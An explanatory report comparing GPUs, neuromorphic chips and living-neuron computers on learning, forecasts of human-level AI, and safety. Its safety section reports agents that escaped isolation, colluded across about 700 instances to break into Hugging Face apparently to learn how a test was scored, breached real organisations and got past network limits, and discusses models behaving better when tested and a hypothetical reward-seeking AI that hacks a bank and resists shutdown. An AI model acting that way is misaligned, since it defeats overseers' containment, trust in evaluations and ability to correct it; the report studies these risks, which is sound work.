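People seem to need far less data than language models. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 60 years takes in about 660 million words, or roughly 880 million tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has processed about 17,000 times as many. A ten-year-old speaks fluently after about a sixth of that 60-year exposure. But the model also learns dozens of languages and far more facts than any person, so the two aren't learning the same things.

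Counting all the senses makes the gap much smaller. The optic nerves carry very roughly a megabyte per second, so a child who is awake 12 hours a day receives about 63 terabytes by the age of four. The model's 15 trillion tokens come to about 60 terabytes of text. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk without sight, so vision probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

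A child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Patel and colleagues call this "pre-training" and give innate threat detection as an example. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is far too little to list the strengths of 150 trillion synapses. Evolution's contribution must be more compact, such as cell types, a rough wiring plan and rules for learning. This is closer to an AI developer's choice of network design and training method than to the weights a language model learns in pre-training.

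To compare people and models fairly, we should either count this preparation for both or give both a new task after it. An adult can learn a card game in a few minutes, and a trained language model can pick up a new format from a few examples in its prompt. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, people still do better than GPT-6 Astra did with the standard software, though their lead is shrinking.

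Cultures inherit cells and their plasticity from evolution, but not the brain's wiring plan, which a child also inherits. In the grid game, the best cultures still learned more per move than the tiny Q-network, though this may not hold up without selecting the best runs. In Xataka's *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena*, Ferrante Neri, a professor of machine learning in Hong Kong who wasn't involved, calls the result promising evidence of learning from limited experience. No culture has learned a harder task, so their sample efficiency on such tasks is still largely unknown.

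Cortical Labs' newest results come from HIVE, a system of 15 linked CL1s that the company presented in October 2026. According to New Atlas' *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, linking seven units raised accuracy at recognising symbols from about 80% to 99%. These are the scores for steering a character through a grid:

| Player | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
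| Q-network | About 32% |
| Best single culture | 40% |
| Several cultures choosing moves together | About 70% |
| Groups of cultures with specialised roles | About 80% |

The result for symbols doesn't require the cultures to cooperate, although New Atlas reports that they appeared to divide up the work by themselves. If seven cultures each chose correctly between two symbols 80% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. With more than two symbols, the wrong votes would be split, so the accuracy could be higher still.

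In the grid test, several cultures competed with one Q-network, so a fair test would let several Q-networks vote too. On what seems to be the same game, a single small network reached about 75% with more training. The results are preliminary, and better experiments might still show a real division of labour.

### Speed and bandwidth

Needing fewer moves helps only if each move is slow or expensive. It would help a lot with a robot that might break. In a simulation, 600 moves would take a culture an hour and a laptop about a second.

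Most of this delay comes from the seconds spent counting spikes and giving feedback. The connection between the cells and the computer takes under a millisecond, according to TechSpot. Better encoders might shorten the delay, but a spike will still last about a millisecond. Electronic neurons can run faster. Intel says Hala Point can run all 1.15 billion of its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, and smaller networks up to 200 times faster.

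The CL1 also passes very little information in and out. In the grid game, the encoder sends one of three signals every six seconds, or about a quarter of a bit per second. But if each of the hardware's 59 electrodes recorded up to one spike per millisecond, the culture could send out 59,000 bits, or about 7 kilobytes, per second. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs, over 100 million times as much. Far more information passes between the neurons within the culture, but the computer can't read most of it.

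### Reliability and lifetime

Johnson Zhou, a scientist at Cortical Labs, told New Atlas that one culture may perform well on a given day while another doesn't. Training a readout on the culture's activity doesn't remove this problem. Technology Networks' *Researchers Train Living Brain Cells To Perform a Pattern Learning Task* describes how a Japanese team used rat neurons to generate waves with periods of 4 to 30 seconds. Software constantly corrected the readout during training, and the researchers say they still need to make the signals more stable after training ends.

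Patel and colleagues say neuromorphic hardware is ahead of living tissue in scale and robustness, although memristors are still unreliable. They also point out that living networks can partly recover from damage by rewiring themselves. That could become an advantage, but the learning experiments with cultures haven't tested it.

Cortical Labs says its cultures live for up to six months, and Fu's team followed its neurons for slightly longer. GPUs usually work for several years.

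### Copying and saving what a machine has learned

Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 GPUs, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Each time, Meta could load a recent copy of the weights and continue. Copying weights also lets thousands of GPUs train on different text and combine their weight changes, so every copy of the model learns from all the text. HIVE combines its cultures' decisions, but can't copy one culture's connections into another.

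Engineers can also save the weights of a digital neuromorphic chip and load them onto an identical one. Copies between analogue chips are only approximate.

Nobody has reported a way to save a trained culture. Technicians can freeze young neurons, but they do it before the cells form the network that learns. Saving what a culture had learned would require keeping its cells alive and preserving the strengths of its synapses.

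Living cultures can quickly lose what they learn. Jacobs reports in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem* that mouse organoids in the pole-balancing experiment reached good control in 46% of test cycles when software chose their training. After about 45 idle minutes, they had lost the improvement.

A newer result seems to suggest the opposite, though the cells may have remembered nothing about their task. *Brain cells for rent* (Al Bayan, 2026) relays a report from *Nature* that a University of Nebraska team trained a CL1 to play Mario Kart within minutes, and that it could still play after training on other tasks. The retention result is unpublished. The team used reservoir computing, so the learning was in a software readout, which can be saved. A saved readout would still work as long as the cells kept responding to signals in roughly the same way.

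### The three routes side by side

In this table, M marks a measured value, C a company claim and E an estimate calculated above. Researchers at Cortical Labs and Honda made the CL1 measurements.

| | Conventional chips | Neuromorphic hardware | Living-neuron hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | H100 | Hala Point | CL1 |
| Power | Up to 700 W (C) | Up to 2,600 W (C) | 22.7 W (M) |
| Power per neuron | No fixed number of neurons | 2.3 microwatts (E) | 113 microwatts (E) |
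| Energy to learn the grid game | About 20 J on a laptop (E) | Unknown | About 31,000 J (E) |
| Practice to reach the same score | At least 20 episodes (M) | Unknown | 5 episodes, best runs only (M) |
| Communication speed | 900 GB per second between GPUs (C) | 5 TB per second between its chips (C) | At most 7 KB per second out of the culture (E) |
| Working life | Several years | Unknown | Up to six months (C) |
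| Saving and copying what it learned | Exact | Exact on digital chips | No known method |

Conventional chips lead in language, coding, mathematics and image recognition, and neither of the other routes has come close. Neuromorphic chips have shown an advantage on small jobs that need an immediate response, such as removing noise from live audio, and in simulating a fruit fly's brain.

Living neurons haven't beaten well-chosen software at any computing task. They are more clearly useful for studying brain tissue, including how it responds to drugs, because a chip can only imitate the cells that researchers want to understand. David Haussler, who worked on the pole-balancing experiment, says the team did it to advance brain research and the treatment of neurological disease, and doesn't want to replace computers with lab-grown tissue.

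## When could each route reach human-level ability?

The date of human-level AI depends heavily on what counts as human-level. One forecaster may mean software that can replace programmers, while another may mean a system that outperforms professionals in every kind of office work. Many people have published dates for AI in general, but hardly anyone has published dates for neuromorphic hardware or living neurons.

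### Forecasts made before November 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting world events) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

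In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. A survey of researchers that Bostrom cited in his 2014 essay for The Conversation also gave 2050, but for the easier test of doing most jobs as well as a typical person.

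The panel may be underestimating the pace. The median expert predicted that the longest task an AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. The criteria, repeated in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market on the same question, require "a single unified software system" that can, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. In August 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with a 25% chance of a date before December 2027 and a 25% chance of one after 2041. The median had barely moved by March 2026, when a copy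 saved by Longterm Wiki showed September 2032.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts narrower milestones. One is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecasts for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. Their main evidence was METR's time horizons, which they now thought were doubling about every four months.

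In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

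log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. But if current uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030. The estimates also depend partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

### The November update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. They now focus on a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

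The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates to mean that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its former rate. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. In those futures, the median arrival date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

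| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | General AI system | July 2032 | None |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
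| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The November update relies heavily on one report about one company. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

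These forecasts also change a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that its forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The exact year in a forecast doesn't mean much, because a few months of evidence can move it by years.

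Nearly all of that evidence comes from conventional chips. Time horizons, programmers' productivity, benchmark scores and AI revenue are almost no help in estimating how soon a culture of neurons could learn to write a program. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the living-neuron data centres as "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream technology. That is a journalist's judgment, and the range is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

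### Estimates based on the brain

An older way to forecast AI starts by asking how much computation a brain does. Joe Carlsmith gave the best-known answer in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods multiplies the number of spikes that reach synapses each second by the FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of each spike:

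(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Carlsmith also used physics to look for an upper limit on the computing power needed. Under Landauer's limit, a 20-watt brain at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. A single H100 chip has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

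The range is wide because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters. The convolutional network that imitated Beniaguev's simulated cell had about 10 million parameters and made a prediction every millisecond. Doing that for every neuron in the brain would take:

10⁷ parameters × 2 FLOP × 1,000 per second × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons = 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second

Spieler's smaller unit imitated the same cell with 8,000 parameters, which reduces the total to 1.4 × 10¹⁸. So a better way of imitating one cell can lower the estimate for the whole brain by a factor of more than 1,000.

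Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She wanted to predict transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Having a brain's computing power isn't enough, because someone also has to train the system, so she compared several estimates of the training required. The lowest starting point was the computation a brain does while a person grows up and learns:

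10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra's highest estimate of the training computation required was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the amount done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Her middle estimates were for training a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. She weighted the estimates and projected when someone could afford that much training, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median date was around 2050.

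Because the estimates span 17 orders of magnitude, the answer depends largely on how much weight each one gets. Training runs have also passed the lowest estimate without producing human-level AI. The 70-billion-parameter model from earlier took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about six times the estimate for a human upbringing. But that model has only one parameter for every 2,100 synapses in a brain. When writing 50 tokens per second, it uses 7 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which is below Carlsmith's range for the brain, yet it can answer questions on far more subjects than most people can. Brains and language models use computation so differently that there is no fixed ratio for converting between them.

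Cotra was right that more computation would drive progress, but she underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two or three years, which makes algorithms about five times as efficient over six years. Epoch later estimated a halving time of eight months, which makes them 512 times as efficient over the same period, at least for language modelling.

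In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate to about 2040. She now works at METR, where colleagues investigate what AI is doing inside AI companies. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

### How far away is a brain's worth of neurons?

To match the brain's 86 billion neurons, the neuron counts of the CL1 and Hala Point would have to double this many times:

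CL1: log₂(86 billion / 200,000) = 18.7

Hala Point: log₂(86 billion / 1.15 billion) = 6.2

If neuron counts doubled every two years, the CL1 would match the human brain's count in about 37 years and Hala Point in about 12. No reliable trend supports that doubling rate. DishBrain reportedly had 800,000 neurons in 2022, so the count in one Cortical Labs culture may have fallen since then. Hala Point is further behind in synapses, needing 10.2 doublings to match the brain.

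A large technology company could buy as many neurons today, artificial or living, as a human brain has, but nobody knows how to turn them into a mind. It would take 75 Hala Points to reach that number with artificial neurons, and they would draw at most 195 kilowatts, about as much as two racks of AI chips. The same number of living neurons would fill 430,000 CL1s, which would cost $15 billion at $35,000 each.

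The missing wiring matters more than the missing neurons. African elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as people, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. A collection of CL1s would have no brain regions, only separate cultures that had each wired themselves.

Training living neurons would also take a long time, because they can't be sped up and a person needs about 18 years of experience to become an adult. A brain-sized culture that learned at a human pace would have to live 36 times as long as the six months Cortical Labs claims for its cultures. The analogue neurons of BrainScaleS-2 run about 1,000 times faster than real ones, so similar hardware could process 18 years of signals in about a week. It would still need an effective training method and a source of experience that ran equally fast.

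Finally, the computer has to communicate with the neurons through electrodes. A brain-sized culture would need about 26 million of them to match the ratio of electrodes to neurons in Zhou's cultures on the CL1.

### Artificial brains that didn't arrive

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does 10 trillion operations per second and predicted that a supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010. Supercomputers had passed it by 2002, but none had human-level intelligence.

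Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said in 2009 that his field could build an artificial human brain within ten years. In 2015, his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. That number would have to double more than 21 times to match a human brain. The Human Brain Project, a European programme he helped start, ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain.

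Neuromorphic hardware raised similar hopes. In 2016, Morgan wrote in *Deep Learning and Neuromorphic Chips* that SpiNNaker would in effect be "the first artificial human brain" once it reached 80 billion neurons, which was expected around 2025. The largest neuromorphic machine unveiled in 2025, Darwin Monkey, had just over 2 billion. Even if SpiNNaker had reached its target, it would only have had the capacity to simulate a brain-sized network, and would still have needed a model of a brain to run.

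In *Neuromorphic Chips*, Elton (2016) cited an estimate by the physicist Konstantin Likharev that a 10-centimetre square of silicon could hold as many neurons and connections as a brain. Elton thought such a chip might be practical in a few years, but nobody has built one. He warned, more accurately, that human-level AI would also need a "cognitive architecture", the way the brain's thousands of parts fit together, and that nobody knew how long it would take to find a suitable one.

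### Are conventional chips enough?

Lifland and colleagues think conventional chips are enough to reach human-level ability, and that AI systems running on these chips will increasingly do the research that improves AI. OpenAI is aiming to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, although Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

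Today's models seem weakest at research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. In the median simulation that matched METR's report, AI had the taste of an average researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the evaluations AI models designed were useful, unless Anthropic's unreleased models are much better. If research taste improves slowly, the 2027 dates are probably too early.

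Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that their errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an answer with no errors is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. But this formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, and they now solve hard problems after writing many thousands of tokens, so the argument is much less convincing than it used to be.

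LeCun's positive proposal is stronger. He wants AI to learn by watching the world and predicting abstract features of what will happen next, instead of every pixel. If human-level ability needs something like this, the forecasts based on language models could be years too early. But the new methods would still run on GPUs. Automated researchers built on language models might even find these methods, so language models could lead to human-level AI without reaching that level themselves.

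FinalSpark's *From digital to biology* (2018) made the stronger claim that digital computers can't reach human-level ability at all, and called relying on them alone "a dead end". The company argued that nobody knew how to connect 100 billion simulated neurons to produce high-level thought, and that computers were too slow. Its own 5-kilowatt server struggled to simulate a few thousand neurons. It also claimed that nobody serious in the field thought artificial neural networks were a realistic way to build general AI.

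FinalSpark has a commercial interest in this argument because it now offers access to living neurons. The evidence since 2018 has gone strongly against the argument, as artificial neural networks have become far more capable even though no one has settled which neuron model is the most realistic. FinalSpark hoped to use the "built-in training capabilities" of real neurons, but researchers still don't know how to direct those capabilities towards a difficult task.

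*Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) proposes replacing both the algorithm and the hardware. The system represents information as small sets of active neurons and learns by switching connections on, without adjusting numerical weights. It retrieves a memory by finding stored sets that match part of the input. This needs no matrix multiplication, so GPUs would give it little advantage, and Overmann suggests computing inside memory chips. He considers a minimal general AI a realistic research goal, but his example of perception is recognising handwritten digits, which conventional networks already did well in the 1990s.

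### How the routes affect one another

Neuromorphic hardware might reach human-level ability only a few years after GPUs do. If developers trained a human-level model on GPUs, engineers could try to adapt it to neuromorphic chips, as Abreu's team did with a small language model. This approach isn't available for living neurons, because nobody can load a model's weights into a culture.

If the adapted chips ran models more cheaply, they could also speed up progress on conventional chips. A company that could run ten times as many AI researchers for the same money would probably make discoveries faster, though less than ten times faster, because the researchers would still need GPUs for their training experiments.

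Neuroscience could help too. Convolutional networks, which AI systems use to recognise images, were partly inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats. If experiments on cultured neurons revealed the rule by which real synapses learn, AI developers could quickly test it on GPUs. Living neurons might therefore contribute most to AI by providing an idea that improves AI on conventional chips.

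This kind of transfer is hard to plan. MICrONS, an American programme described in Morgan's article, aimed to transform machine learning by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms. In 2025, its researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about half a billion synapses. The map is a valuable resource for neuroscience, but it has not yet led to a major AI method.

AI could in turn speed up research on living neurons, for example by choosing which of thousands of encoder settings to try. But the neurons would still need time to mature. Suppose an experiment takes 120 days, and the neurons spend 60 of them maturing on the array. If AI makes the rest of the work ten times as fast, the experiment still takes 66 days, so the whole experiment is only 1.8 times as fast. Testing many cultures at once would help, but each round would still have to wait for the cells.

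New neuromorphic chips take months to manufacture, while a researcher can change a program on a GPU in minutes. Faster AI research will therefore probably widen the lead of conventional chips at first.

### What would change the timelines?

Evidence on the 2027 forecasts for conventional chips should arrive soon. The forecasts would look much stronger if METR found a similar acceleration at OpenAI or Google and could publish the evidence, or if AI systems began to complete months-long research projects without help. They would look weaker if Anthropic's benchmark scores returned to their growth rate from before October 2025, or if staff kept reporting large productivity gains while the models improved no faster. A deliberate pause would delay human-level AI without showing that it was any harder to build.

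Another record neuron count should barely change estimates of when neuromorphic hardware could reach human-level ability. It would matter more if a neuromorphic chip trained a good language model by itself, or ran a large one on less measured energy than a well-optimised GPU system. The first would suggest that neuromorphic hardware could advance on its own, and the second that it could take over running models developed on GPUs.

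Any date for human-level ability in living neurons is a guess until someone finds a trend that forecasters can extrapolate. The most useful experiment would test whether bigger cultures learn better. Researchers could give the same task, with the same fixed software, to cultures of 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 neurons. Forecasters would have a trend to work from if performance improved reliably with size and the cultures remembered what they had learned for weeks.

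## What dangers does each route bring, and which safety methods carry over?

The danger from an AI system depends on what it can do and how well people can control it, which depends partly on its hardware. On conventional chips, engineers can copy a language model exactly, stop it mid-sentence and restart it from the same point, and much of today's safety testing relies on this. They can do most of the same things with digital neuromorphic chips, but almost none of them with living neurons.

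| | Conventional chips | Neuromorphic hardware | Living-neuron hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Exact | Exact on digital chips, approximate on analogue ones | No known method |
| Pausing | Yes | Yes on digital chips | The task can stop, but the cells keep changing |
| Restoring an earlier state | Yes | Yes on digital chips | No known method |
| Inspection | Every number is readable, but few are understood | Similar on digital chips, harder on analogue ones | One electrode for about 3,300 neurons |
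| Repeating a test | From an identical start | From an identical start on digital chips | Each test may change the culture |
| Change after testing | Weights usually fixed, but memory can grow | Only if learning on the chip is switched on | Constant |

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

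Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

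Nobody had authorised any of this, and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to take over anything larger. But the incidents show that current agents can cause harm while doing ordinary tasks, and that companies have repeatedly failed to contain them. Neither of the other routes has produced a system that could do anything similar.

### What exact copies and readable weights allow

Evaluators can give thousands of copies of a model the same task, or change one sentence of the instructions and see what difference it makes. Every copy starts in the same state, so one test doesn't affect the next. If a model gets through n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

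p ≈ 3/n

After passing 3,000 tests without a failure, the model might still fail once in 1,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, that would be 1,000 daily failures. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. However, a model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or real use might include situations nobody thought to test.

Because the weights are readable, researchers can also record every number the network computes, change some of them and see how the output changes. This can reveal which parts of the network contribute to a behaviour. Understanding the whole network is much harder. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of brain-like AI, points out that some learned patterns may have no simple description, such as the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charismatic. Even if researchers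 could explain one pattern with careful work, there might be millions more. He is writing about future brain-like systems, but both problems also apply to language models.

Exact copying helps thieves as well as evaluators. The 140-gigabyte model from earlier would take about two minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The recipient would need suitable GPUs to run it, but switching off the original would not stop the copy.

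### Testing a system that keeps learning

Most agents today run on weights that the developer fixes before release. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), every later change requires new evaluation and safety checks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is the loss of its certification, rather than the expense of computing time. Benchmark scores, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, so they may no longer hold once those weights change.

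Learning can also undo safety training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that malicious users could feed a model harmful data, or that it could lose its safety training by accident while learning something else. Such an accidental loss would be a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones.

Freezing the weights doesn't completely solve the problem, because an agent can also learn by storing its experience outside the network. *Learning on the Job* tested such agents against one that could only look things up in a fixed set of documents. Their success rate was 1.6 times as high when they were told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times as high when they received corrections after failures. An agent that improves this much may also behave differently in ways that matter for safety,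 even though its weights haven't changed since evaluators tested it.

For this reason, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating changes to an agent's memory, instructions and tools as updates too. Developers should save each version, retest it on past failures, release it gradually and go back to the old version if safety gets worse. *Physical AI* (2026) proposes a similar process for robots, which would send their experience to the developer and receive an update only after it passes tests of both old and new skills. These steps slow improvement and work only if the developer can restore an earlier version.

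*Position* (2026) argues that a fixed system isn't a safer alternative, because as the world changes, either the system's performance gets worse or people have to step in, which brings its own risks. This is a good reason to update systems, but not to let them update themselves without checks. Testing each new version before release slows updates somewhat but keeps most of their benefit.

A system that keeps learning might change its goals. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways this could happen. In "motivation drift", something that used to lead to a reward becomes a goal in itself, as money does for many people. Fixing the goals in advance would prevent this, but it leaves the agent open to "representation drift", in which the goal stays the same but the agent's understanding of it changes. An agent told to make people happy might start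 by being kind to them and later decide that forcing drugs on them works better.

Fixing an agent's goals to prevent motivation drift can make its behaviour more vulnerable to changes in its beliefs. Someone who helps the poor for religious reasons often continues after losing their faith, because helping has become a goal of its own. Motivation drift has kept that person helping, and an agent with fixed goals would lack this protection. The argument relies on human examples and hasn't been tested on powerful AI systems.

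### Learning on cheap chips

Some neuromorphic chips are harder to test because they can keep learning after they leave the factory. Suppose a company tests one hearing aid and sells 10,000 copies, each of which adapts to its owner. A month later, the copies have 10,000 different networks, none of them exactly the one the company tested. If the chips are digital, the company could collect some of the new weights and test them, but if they are analogue, it would have to test the devices themselves, because the same weights behave slightly differently on another chip. The simplest safeguard is to switch learning off or limit how far it can change the network.

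Low power brings a different danger, because it can make misuse harder to detect and stop. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can monitor its use and cut off anyone who misuses it. Based on BrainChip's figures, a 15-watt-hour phone battery could power BrainChip's AKD1500 chip alone for about 50 hours. If a device with such a chip never connected to a network, nobody could monitor it or switch it off remotely.

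A cheap, capable agent that nobody can monitor is still speculative on neuromorphic hardware. The language model that Abreu's team ran on Loihi 2 scored only a little better than guessing. Phones with conventional chips are likely to raise the same problem sooner. A more immediate concern is that efficient chips could let drones and surveillance cameras identify targets for longer without an operator.

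### Would a brain-like algorithm be safer?

Most of the debate about brain-like AI concerns algorithms, which could run on any suitable chip. In a 2014 essay for The Conversation, Bostrom worried that programmers might borrow a few of the brain's principles and build a powerful AI without knowing why it worked. He expected research on whole brain emulation to produce this kind of AI before it could copy a person. He preferred a mathematical approach, because it would force the builders to understand their system and might let them prove how it would behave.

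Bostrom was right that people could build powerful AI without understanding it, but this problem isn't unique to copying the brain. He had the same objection to brute computing force, which today's language models use heavily. His prediction about emulation research has less support so far, since language models became powerful without that research.

The objection that such an AI would lack human motives comes from *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), not from the essay. The review notes that an exact copy of a human brain would keep the person's safeguards, while an AI only inspired by the brain might not.

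David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly were more hopeful, arguing in 2017 that if an AI's thinking is modelled on ours, we can sensibly reason about it as we would about a person. Psychologists know a lot about human drives, so developers could anticipate dangers and plan a suitable upbringing for the AI. Social drives might help it learn and also make it friendlier. They answered the objection about lost safeguards by saying that it will probably be hard to prove anything about any kind of AGI. That is a fair reply to people who prefer mathematical designs, but it doesn't replace the missing safeguards.

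Two of the four have since moved in opposite directions. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), Herd still accepts much of the reasoning but rejects the optimistic conclusions. He thinks a brain-like AI probably won't have our social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Even an AI that had them might not behave well, since people behave well partly because of the society around them, and an AI wouldn't be in the same position. Jilk goes further than before in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, proposing an AI that resembles a human mind throughout and grows up in a caring environment. But a child responds to care partly because of instincts it already has, so this plan depends on the social instincts that Herd thinks an AI probably won't have.

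In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes explains why it might be missing. He divides the brain into a large part, including the cortex, that learns almost everything during life, and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. He thinks the large part provides most of our intelligence, while the small part determines what we ultimately care about.

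A developer who copied the learning part would then have to choose which drives to add. Some, such as curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence. Sympathy and guilt apparently aren't, because some sociopaths are highly intelligent and understand ethics well without caring about it. Developers could therefore leave those drives out and add simpler ones of their own.

Byrnes imagines an AI that gets a reward whenever a certain bank balance rises. While the AI is weak, it may do useful work to raise the balance. Once it is capable enough, it may find that hacking the bank is easier and that people who could switch it off threaten its reward. He concludes that by default a brain-like AI would have dangerous, nonhuman motives.

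His argument depends on a disputed view of the brain. Many evolutionary psychologists think that the cortex contains a lot of innate structure. If they are right, a copy of it might have some human tendencies. Companies also have reasons to avoid building an AI that robs banks, although Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would reliably keep a powerful AI under control.

If he is right, we could learn little about brain-like AI from language models' good test results. He thinks language models follow instructions fairly sensibly because they learned mainly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AI would learn mainly from rewards. The difference may be shrinking, since developers now also train language models heavily with reinforcement learning. The Hugging Face agents' interest in how their test was scored looks like the kind of behaviour he worries about, though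 it doesn't confirm his whole theory.

Byrnes outlines two possible solutions in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*. Researchers could find a way to directly control what the AI is trying to do, or they could figure out how human social instincts work and build them into the AI.

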